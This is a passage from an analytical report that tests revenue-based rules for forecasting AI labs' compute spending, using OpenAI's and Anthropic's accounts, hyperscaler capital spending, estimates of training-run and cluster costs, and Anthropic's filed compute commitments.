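The compute line is close to what Anthropic paid for compute in each period because the company has rented nearly all of it. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Tully writes that the company has now begun to buy chips for some data centres that other firms operate. As it buys more chips, its yearly compute expense will fall further behind its spending, because amortisation spreads the cost of the chips over several years.

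Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. When a cloud company sells a model for $100 and keeps $20, the lab may record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, or revenue of $80. Under accounting rules, this depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. Two labs with identical sales could therefore report different revenue, and the same budget fraction φ would give them different budgets.

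Anthropic has also revised its third-quarter revenue once already, from the $16.8 billion it first showed investors to $16.956 billion in the amended filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the earlier figure from Bloomberg. The difference is about 1%, much too small to affect any backtest.

### Losses that are not spending

Net losses are a poor measure of what these companies spend. OpenAI's 2025 net loss attributable to the company was $38.5 billion, but its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Most of the difference came from a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of financial instruments held by investors, partly offset by losses attributed to other owners.

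Anthropic lost $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $94 billion of that loss came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Accounting rules count such a rise as a loss, although no money leaves the company. The operating loss for the same months was $1.26 billion.

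### Run rates at the end of each year

Many public figures for AI revenue are run rates. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave annualised revenue of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said his company reached about $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and Sacra estimates $9 billion at the end of 2025. The next table compares these figures with recognised revenue, in billions of dollars.

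| Year | OpenAI, run rate | OpenAI, recognised | Anthropic, run rate | Anthropic, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | about 1 | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.386 |
| 2025 | over 20 | 13.07 | 9 | 4.585 |

The run rate is 1.5 to 2.6 times recognised revenue, and the gap is wider for Anthropic, which grew faster. A forecaster at the time would usually have had only the run rate, because the accounts came out much later. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2023, for example, became public in autumn 2026.

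Run rates are also easier to get wrong. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October correction of its run rate from $70 billion to about $50 billion. The quarterly figures support the correction, at least if OpenAI counted the same kinds of sales in its quarterly revenue and its run rate. Revenue that grows by almost 50% a quarter grows by about 14% a month. If the third quarter brought in $10 billion, September brought in about $3.8 billion, an annual rate of $45 billion, and October's rate would be near $52 billion.

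### xAI

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 and had used up $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of that year.

The later figures are harder to interpret because they combine xAI with the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Its prospectus shows an AI segment, which includes X, with revenue of about $3 billion in 2025 and capital spending of about $13 billion. X earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and probably accounts for most of the segment's revenue. A forecaster could put xAI's 2025 revenue at a few hundred million dollars or $3 billion, depending on whether they count X.

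xAI buys its own chips, so the $13 billion is a cluster cost and cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute expense. Spread over five years, it would be $2.6 billion a year.

From 2026 the revenue is also harder to interpret, because Anthropic now rents computing capacity from Musk's company. The rent is AI income in a broad sense, but it comes from owning data centres, so it is a poor measure of what customers pay for xAI's own models.

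### Google and Meta

Google and Meta both build frontier models and have far more revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $403 billion in 2025, and Meta took in about $201 billion. Neither company reports how much of this came from AI.

Google earns some AI revenue directly, from consumers who subscribe to its Gemini assistant and businesses that pay to use Gemini models through Google Cloud. But Alphabet reports the subscriptions together with other products, such as YouTube subscriptions and phones, and the model sales together with ordinary cloud services. It also reports part of the cost of developing its general models in a group-wide category, separate from the sales those models support.

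Most of the value is probably indirect. Meta uses machine learning to choose which advertisement each person sees, and better choices bring in more money. Its revenue rose by about $36 billion in 2025, but nobody can observe what it would have earned without better AI, so the part of the increase due to AI can't be calculated directly. The company can run experiments on single changes to its advertising system, but adding up the results would not show what a whole research programme was worth. The systems that choose advertisements are also largely different from the frontier models whose costs a forecaster wants to predict.

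Meta's AI revenue for 2025 depends heavily on what is counted. It was small if only direct sales of AI products count, $36 billion if all of the year's revenue growth counts, and nearly $200 billion if all the advertising that AI systems helped to place counts. With a φ of one half, the rule would set the following year's budget at almost nothing in the first case, $18 billion in the second and nearly $100 billion in the third.

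Spending on AI compute is also unclear. Alphabet's capital spending rose from $32 billion in 2023 to $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025, and Meta's rose from $28 billion to $39 billion and then $72 billion. These totals cover all the companies' data centres, including those that run search, video and social networks. Alphabet's also include machines it rents to other firms, including Anthropic.

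Adding up AI revenue across the industry can also double-count money that one company pays another to rent machines. The $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 was a cost to OpenAI and income to Microsoft. A total that included both OpenAI's sales and Microsoft's AI income would count some of the same dollars twice, first when a customer paid OpenAI and again when OpenAI paid for its computing.

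A direct test of the revenue-tied rules therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which skews the sample. Outside investors funded both young companies heavily in these years, and the sample leaves out the frontier developers that could pay for much of their building from advertising profits.

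## What training runs, clusters and compute contracts cost

Figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills come from company accounts, or from estimates close to them. Nobody publishes accounts for a single training run or cluster, so outsiders estimate those costs from chip counts, prices and technical details of the models. Estimates for the same run can differ severalfold. Published totals for Anthropic's compute contracts range from $518 billion to $901 billion, even though the company has had to disclose its contracts.

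### Final training runs

The length of a run is often unknown, so Cottier and colleagues usually amortise its hardware by the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour:

hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

The value at the start includes the chip's share of the server and the network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Electricity comes on top:

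energy cost = chip-hours × power rating × share of the rating used × data-centre overhead × price of electricity

For frontier models, chips made up 44% of the total on average, the rest of the server 29% and the network 17%, which leaves about a tenth for energy.

The cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can be estimated because Meta disclosed that the run took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 3,500 chip-years. If each chip cost $45,000, including its share of the server and network, and was a year old when training began, the hardware cost of the run is about $37 million. Electricity adds roughly $3 million. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would have cost $62 million.

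Denain and Wu use a formula for runs whose chip-hours are unknown:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, is assumed to be between 15% and 35% for most training. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out to 30.5 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, very close to Meta's figure, and 71 million at 15%. With rental prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour, a forecaster who knew only the amount of computation would put the cost between $46 million and $214 million.

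The choice between purchase and rental prices matters most for Google, which designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, much less than a cloud customer pays. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a cost of $40 million from the value the hardware lost, while Stanford's AI Index for 2024 estimated $78 million from rental prices. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the two estimates were $30 million and $191 million.

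The estimated growth rate depends less on the method. Cottier and colleagues estimate from 41 models released between 2015 and 2023 that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gives 2.5-fold, and leaving out models trained on Google's chips raises the estimate to about threefold. The trend line explains only 58% of the variation in cost between models, so any one run can fall well above or below it.

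For more recent runs the evidence is thinner:

| Run | Date | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Value lost by the hardware, plus energy |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | Value lost by the hardware, plus energy |
| All OpenAI's final runs, including GPT-4.5 | 2024 spending | $500 million | Share of R&D compute spending |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Chip-hours at about $2 each |
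| Largest run of 2026 | 2026 | $1–3 billion | Calculated below |

The $500 million for OpenAI covers several models, so GPT-4.5, the largest of them, cost less than that. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used the equivalent of 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4. Training costs grew 2.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 if GPT-4 is put at $40 million, and 2.2-fold a year if it is put at $78 million. The $78 million figure is the fairer comparison because it is a rental price, like the Grok 4 estimate.

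The cost of final training runs did not rise with every release. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. A cost series built from each lab's newest model would therefore have dipped in mid-2025, even as total research spending kept rising.

Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The outside estimates for 2024 and 2025 are about half that or less. He may have been counting experiments as well, or runs that never led to a release.

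The 2026 figure in the table has to be estimated from the size of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If a lab used the whole site for one run for three months, the equipment would lose about $2.4 billion in value, and electricity and buildings would bring the total to about $2.7 billion. Few labs would stop everything else for that long, so $3 billion is a reasonable ceiling.

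An estimate based on OpenAI's spending is lower. Its compute bill was roughly $12 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research still took five sevenths of the bill, as in 2024, and final training runs took a tenth of research spending, then all its final runs together cost about $0.8 billion that quarter. A run spread over two quarters could cost more than $1 billion. Both calculations depend on ratios from other years or other sites, and the true cost could be outside the range.

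### How much of R&D compute goes to final runs

Denain and Wu could check the 9.6% figure for OpenAI against data from MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
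|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the final runs. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, rental price and, where a company had not disclosed it, training compute, and calculated the share for each combination. Much of the spread comes from one video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is a lower bound, because they removed the models' final runs from the numerator but could not remove the experiments behind them from the denominator.

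The estimate is also weak for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This stage uses chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. The lower range would at least double the estimated cost of this stage and raise the share that goes to final runs. Z.ai's 12.3% share, by contrast, is probably a little too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside cloud companies and leaves out research on machines it owned.

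Smaller developers may need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also point out that these are shares of spending. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers pause between them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

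The multiple of about ten for frontier labs is based on only one year at OpenAI. A lab that spent more of its budget on a few very large runs could have a multiple of four or five, as MiniMax did.

### Clusters and the price of a gigawatt

Clusters have grown quickly since GPT-4, which used $800 million of hardware. By September 2024, xAI was operating Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. SemiAnalysis estimated that a cluster of that size needed more than $4 billion of servers and about 150 megawatts of power. Networking and other equipment bring the total equipment cost to $4–5 billion.

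xAI then doubled the cluster. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put its hardware at $7 billion for 200,000 chips. That works out at $35,000 a chip, compared with $40,000–50,000 for the original system, and the difference is a fair indication of how far such estimates can be off.

The next step in scale was OpenAI's one-gigawatt site at Abilene, which it uses through the cloud company Oracle. Nesov estimated that the site would cost at least $22 billion, and Epoch AI estimated $32 billion in late 2025. Epoch AI later estimated $38 billion for a typical gigawatt, which would imply a higher cost for Abilene. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site, which suggests a total above $50 billion with buildings included.

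| Cluster | In service | Estimated cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster | 2022 | $0.8 billion | Hardware |
| Colossus, 100,000 chips | 2024 | $4–5 billion | Hardware |
| Colossus, 200,000 chips | 2025 | $7 billion | Hardware |
| Abilene | 2026 | $22–32 billion, perhaps more | Whole site |

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach about a gigawatt each during 2026: Abilene, Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, xAI's second Colossus in Memphis, Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. Construction often runs late, so these dates were uncertain. At $38 billion a gigawatt, a site that reached a gigawatt would have cost almost fifty times as much as GPT-4's hardware.

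Estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary mainly because they include different things. The 100,000-chip system costs $27–33 billion a gigawatt for hardware alone. This agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion, of which hardware is 80%, or about $30 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt cost $50–60 billion in all, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. He was describing his own market, and he may have had newer and more expensive chips in mind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave figures in October 2025 that come to about $47 billion a gigawatt, but he was describing the cost of owning the capacity over several years.

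Measuring growth requires costs that cover the same things, such as hardware alone. If 80% of the $32 billion for Abilene is equipment, the site's hardware cost about 32 times as much as GPT-4's did four years earlier, an increase of 2.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of hardware used to train frontier models grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. Pilz and colleagues found 1.9-fold annual growth for the largest AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, whether or not they had trained a frontier model. Over four years, the difference between 1.9 and 2.5 compounds to a factor of three.

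### Anthropic's commitments, counted five ways

Anthropic's commitments grew while it was preparing its share sale, and each version of its paperwork gave reporters something different to add up.

| Count | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported 29 September | Deals with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | Public filing, 26 October | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026–2027, plus later capacity |
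| $630 billion | Public filing, 26 October | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed in October |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment, 10 November | The same, updated |

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story, lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD, for a total of $518 billion. The first four add up to $414 billion, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI agreements at 90 days' notice, so that part is less binding than a debt.

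A month later, Tully counted $630 billion and put the non-cancellable share at 70%, or $441 billion. The total had grown by $112 billion, but the non-cancellable part had grown by only about $27 billion. Much of the increase came from Anthropic's deals with Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that by October these deals were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, $36 billion more than in the draft.

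Forlini's own total starts from $417 billion of deals lasting between one and twenty years and adds $125–150 billion for capacity that begins between 2028 and 2031. She writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion on 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with other readings of the filing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the same sum as future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that on 30 June Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases signed but not yet started. If both are right, Anthropic signed nearly $100 billion of leases after June, and the December date is probably a misreading of an accounting cut-off.

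The figure jumped to $895.4 billion when Anthropic filled in a total it had left blank in October. Rijo reports that the new number covers purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Part of the extra $265 billion probably comes from Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to equip data centres that partners build and run. Forlini puts its rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

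Electricity contracts also raise the total. Some run for twenty years, four times as long as the chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. A commitment to buy power in 2044 is weak evidence of how much computing Anthropic will use to train models in the next few years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030. If that includes the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, about $381 billion is left for the next three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion, spread over 2031 to 2045, comes to about $30 billion a year. For comparison, Anthropic's compute bill for the twelve months to September 2026 was $21.8 billion.

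The firmest of these costs is what Anthropic owes the three large clouds whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts this at $276.2 billion, made up of $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment. Such commitments have grown quickly. Anthropic announced a $30 billion deal with Microsoft in November 2025, and a year later the figure was about 50% higher.

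### OpenAI's contracts and plans

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its total compute commitments have to be estimated from announcements. The largest contracts it signed in 2025 were about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, or about $610 billion over periods of different lengths. In October 2025, Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, which he later said was spread over eight years. That figure included partnerships with chipmakers that had no fixed price or were still letters of intent.

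In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That figure is close to $610 billion by coincidence, since several of the contracts run past 2030 and OpenAI also buys compute elsewhere. OpenAI can change its $600 billion plan, whereas Anthropic's $900.9 billion consists of signed agreements. If the plan covers the five years from 2026, it averages $120 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's compute bill of about $17 billion in 2025.

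Stargate, the $500 billion building programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025, should not be added to either number. OpenAI expected to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, and much of the capacity that OpenAI rents from Oracle is part of the same programme.

### Hyperscaler capital spending

Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta is the best documented of these series, because all four report it every quarter. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its figures are sums of calendar quarters. They also include equipment acquired through finance leases.

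| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, company guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 154 | 250 | 413 | 720–740 |

The 2026 column comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter to reach their guidance.

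Total spending grew 1.6-fold in 2024, almost 1.7-fold in 2025 and, if the guidance holds, about 1.8-fold in 2026. That is slower than the 2.4-fold growth in the cost of frontier clusters, partly because the totals started from a large base of spending on ordinary cloud servers, warehouses and offices. Amazon's figure includes its delivery network. AI spending has grown faster than the total, but the companies don't report it separately.

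Company guidance is itself a forecast, and in 2026 it began too low. In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion, a total that includes Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft. By July the range was $720–745 billion. In October Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, which lowered the total slightly.

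## How far the revenue rules missed

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024. A forecaster who assumed it could spend all of that on research in 2025 (φ = 1) would have predicted $3.7 billion. OpenAI's research and development expense that year was $19.18 billion, or 5.2 times the prediction. Salaries make up part of that expense, but OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft alone came to $10.59 billion, 2.9 times the prediction. These factors and the ones below are original calculations from the labs' accounts and outside estimates, so errors in either source carry over.

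### Two labs and three budget fractions

The tests below apply φ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 to each lab's recognised revenue for the previous calendar year. The factor for any other φ is the factor at φ = 1 divided by φ. For example, Bain's ratio implies a φ of 0.75 when revenue triples, which raises the factor of 5.2 above to 6.9.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Half of a $17 billion bill is $8.5 billion, a little less than the research payments to Microsoft, so R&D compute was probably between $8.5 billion and $10.6 billion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. Anthropic's 2026 total below, $28.7 billion, assumes that the fourth quarter equals the third. Its compute spending has risen every quarter since the start of 2025,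 so the true total and the factor will probably be higher.

Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Lab and year | Measure | Revenue the year before | Spending | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024 | R&D compute | 1 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI 2024 | Compute bill | 1 | 7 | 35 | 14 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI 2025 | R&D expense, with staff | 3.7 | 19.18 | 26 | 10 | 5.2 |
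| OpenAI 2025 | R&D payments to Microsoft | 3.7 | 10.59 | 14 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI 2025 | Compute bill | 3.7 | 17 | 23 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI 2026 | Compute bill, committed | 13.07 | 50 | 19 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic 2024 | Compute bill | 0.041 | 2.4 | 290 | 120 | 59 |
| Anthropic 2025 | Compute bill | 0.386 | 7.33 | 95 | 38 | 19 |
| Anthropic 2026 | Compute bill, Q4 assumed | 4.585 | 28.7 | 31 | 13 | 6.3 |

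Every factor is well above 1, even if a lab could spend all of the previous year's revenue on compute. Anthropic spent 19 times its 2024 revenue on compute in 2025. Starting the test earlier would not be useful for Anthropic because it had almost no revenue in 2022, so the rule predicts a 2023 compute budget near zero whatever φ is. Epoch AI's Josh You puts its actual 2023 compute spending at $433 million in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

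The factors for compute bills fell every year for both labs, but the shortfall in dollars grew. With φ at 1, the rule's forecast for OpenAI was about $6 billion too low in 2024, $13 billion in 2025 and $37 billion in 2026.

For a forecast of AI progress, how late it reaches a given level of compute matters more than how many dollars it misses by. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a forecast that is too low by a factor of 7 reaches each level of compute about 17 months late. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 4.6 is about 13 months late, and one that is too low by a factor of 3.8 is about a year late. With φ at 0.2, all three delays are longer than two years.

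OpenAI's 2025 bill is an estimate, so the factor is uncertain. The $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports have put at 20%. Without that share, and ignoring other suppliers, the bill would be about $14.6 billion and the factor 3.9. The ceiling of about $27 billion from the audited accounts would give a factor of 7.3.

Measuring in gigawatts gives much the same answer. Nesov's affordability rule divides the budget by $10–15 billion for each gigawatt used for a year, so $3.7 billion buys 0.25 to 0.37 gigawatts. OpenAI reported 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, an average of about 1.1 over the year if capacity grew at a constant percentage rate. The rule therefore underpredicted capacity by a factor of 3.1 to 4.6.

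### Final training runs

The rule was much more accurate for final training runs, though for some years and values of φ it overestimated their cost. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $0.5 billion, which is what the rule gives when φ is 0.5.

There is no comparable estimate for 2025. If final runs again took 9.6% of R&D compute spending, the share that Denain and Wu report for 2024, they cost $0.8–1 billion. For 2026, the table assumes that OpenAI paid for the year's largest run, at $1–3 billion.

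| Run | Revenue base, $ billion | Cost, $ billion | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released 2023 | 0.03 | 0.078 | 13 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| All OpenAI final runs, 2024 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All OpenAI final runs, 2025 | 3.7 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.1–1.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Largest run, 2026 | 13.07 | 1–3 | 0.4–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

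GPT-4's cost here is the rental estimate. The revenue bases for both GPT-4 and Grok 4 make the rule's miss look smaller. For GPT-4, the base is OpenAI's sales in 2022, although OpenAI trained much of the model during that year. For Grok 4, it is four times xAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which is probably much more than the company earned in 2024. Even so, xAI, which had few customers, spent more on one training run than the rule allows.

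For OpenAI, the rule's 2024 prediction looks accurate because two errors cancel. Forecasters who set φ at 0.5 usually mean it to cover all research, and OpenAI's research compute cost ten times the predicted $0.5 billion. But only about a tenth of that compute went to final runs, so someone who read the $0.5 billion as the cost of the year's final runs would have been right by accident, with no reason to expect the match to last. By 2026 the same φ predicts $6.5 billion, at least twice the likely cost of the largest run.

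Many forecasts use the compute of a single training run to predict what a model can do. For those forecasts, a revenue-tied rule with φ between 0.2 and 0.5 was not badly wrong about OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. It was much further off for quantities that depend on the whole research budget, such as the number of experiments a lab can run.

### Clusters and commitments

A lab commits to a cluster well before it is running, so the result depends on which year's revenue the rule uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site, which entered service in 2026, costs about $32 billion. With φ at 1, the factor is 2.4 against OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But OpenAI announced Stargate, which includes the site, in January 2025, and against revenue for 2024, its last full year at that point, the factor is 8.6.

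Other clusters give factors at least as large:

- GPT-4's hardware cost $0.8 billion, 27 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue.
- Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic would cost about $38 billion at a gigawatt, 8.3 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue and 98 times its 2024 revenue.
- xAI bought $4–5 billion of equipment for the first Colossus when it had almost no sales, so the rule has no useful prediction for it.

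With φ at 0.2, each of these factors is five times as large. If the forecaster uses the revenue known when the lab committed, the rule misses cluster cost by more than the compute bill. One defence of the rule is that labs rent most of these sites. For example, Amazon paid for the Indiana site, and its cost is only a few per cent of Amazon's yearly sales.

Contracts give the largest multiples of revenue, mostly because they run for many years. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that Anthropic told investors in December 2025 it would spend $180 billion on renting servers by 2029, which is 39 times its 2025 revenue. The deals it had announced by September 2026 were worth $517 billion over about ten years, or 113 times that revenue. The $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November is 195 times that revenue.

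Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for servers until May 2029, unless either side cancels with 90 days' notice. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than three times what the rule with φ = 1 allowed for the whole company in 2026.

The fairest comparison uses only commitments due within a year. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Its revenue in the twelve months before that date was $35.3 billion, which gives a factor of 2.0 with φ at 1 and 4.0 with φ at 0.5. Anthropic could still sign more contracts for the same months, which would raise the factor. One year earlier, the same calculation with actual compute spending gives a factor between 7.4 and 8.6, depending on how much of Anthropic's 2024 revenue came in the fourth quarter.

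### Missing the level, missing the growth

The proportional rule predicted far too little spending but too much growth in it. The two errors are easy to separate, because the underprediction factor changes from one year to the next by a simple ratio:

factor this year = factor last year × growth in spending / growth in the revenue that the rule uses

If spending and revenue grow equally fast, the factor stays the same. If revenue grows faster, the factor falls, and eventually the rule predicts too much spending.

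Revenue grew faster than compute spending from 2024 to 2025. OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5-fold, its research and development expense 2.5-fold and its compute bill 2.4-fold. Anthropic's revenue rose almost twelvefold and its compute bill about threefold. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending also grew faster than OpenAI's over a longer period, fourfold a year compared with threefold. In 2026, OpenAI's compute spending may grow faster than its revenue. 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026) gives its revenue as $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, its revenue for the year would be 2.5 times the 2025 figure, while its committed compute spending is 2.9 times the 2025 figure.

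The growth-matching rule starts from what a lab spent, so it cannot have the same error in the level of spending. It predicts spending of $25.9 billion for OpenAI in 2025, which is $7 billion times the company's 3.7-fold revenue growth from 2023 to 2024.

| Lab and year | Last year's compute bill | Revenue growth used | Prediction | Actual | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025 | 7 | 3.7 | 26 | 17 | 0.66 |
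| OpenAI 2026 | 17 | 3.5 | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Anthropic 2025 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 23 | 7.33 | 0.32 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 7.33 | 11.9 | 87 | 28.7 | 0.33 |

Growth-matching overpredicted all four times, by about a fifth at best and threefold at worst. Combining the two labs and using year-end run rates gives a steadier result, a factor of 0.78 in both years. Combining them helps because, as You and Bye point out, some of Anthropic's extreme growth came from catching up with OpenAI.

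Growth-matching missed mainly on R&D compute. It predicted that OpenAI would spend $18.5 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about twice the actual figure. R&D compute spending grew only about twofold, from $5 billion in 2024 to between $8.5 billion and $10.6 billion in 2025. Over the same period, spending on serving users grew from about $2 billion to between $6 billion and $8.5 billion, a three- to fourfold rise, close to OpenAI's revenue growth. Serving more paying customers takes more chips, but it doesn't directly require more experiments. Growth-matching is therefore a reasonable rule for the cost of serving users but a poor one for R&D compute.

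### A budget fraction fitted to the early years

A forecaster who noticed that φ = 1 was too low might raise φ to fit the record. The φ that would have made the 2024 prediction exact equals the factor by which the prediction missed at φ = 1, which was 7.0 for OpenAI and 59 for Anthropic.

With those values held fixed, the rules overpredict heavily within two years. For OpenAI, a φ of 7.0 predicts compute spending of $26 billion in 2025 and $91 billion in 2026, compared with $17 billion and about $50 billion in spending. For Anthropic, a φ of 59 predicts $23 billion in 2025, three times the actual bill, and about $270 billion in 2026, more than nine times that year's bill. Applied to Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, the same φ predicts almost $3 trillion for 2027, four times what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend on all their capital projects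 in 2026.

Recalculating φ every year reduces the proportional rule's errors, but it turns the rule into growth-matching. If φ is last year's spending divided by revenue from the year before that, multiplying it by last year's revenue gives the growth-matching formula and the same four overpredictions.

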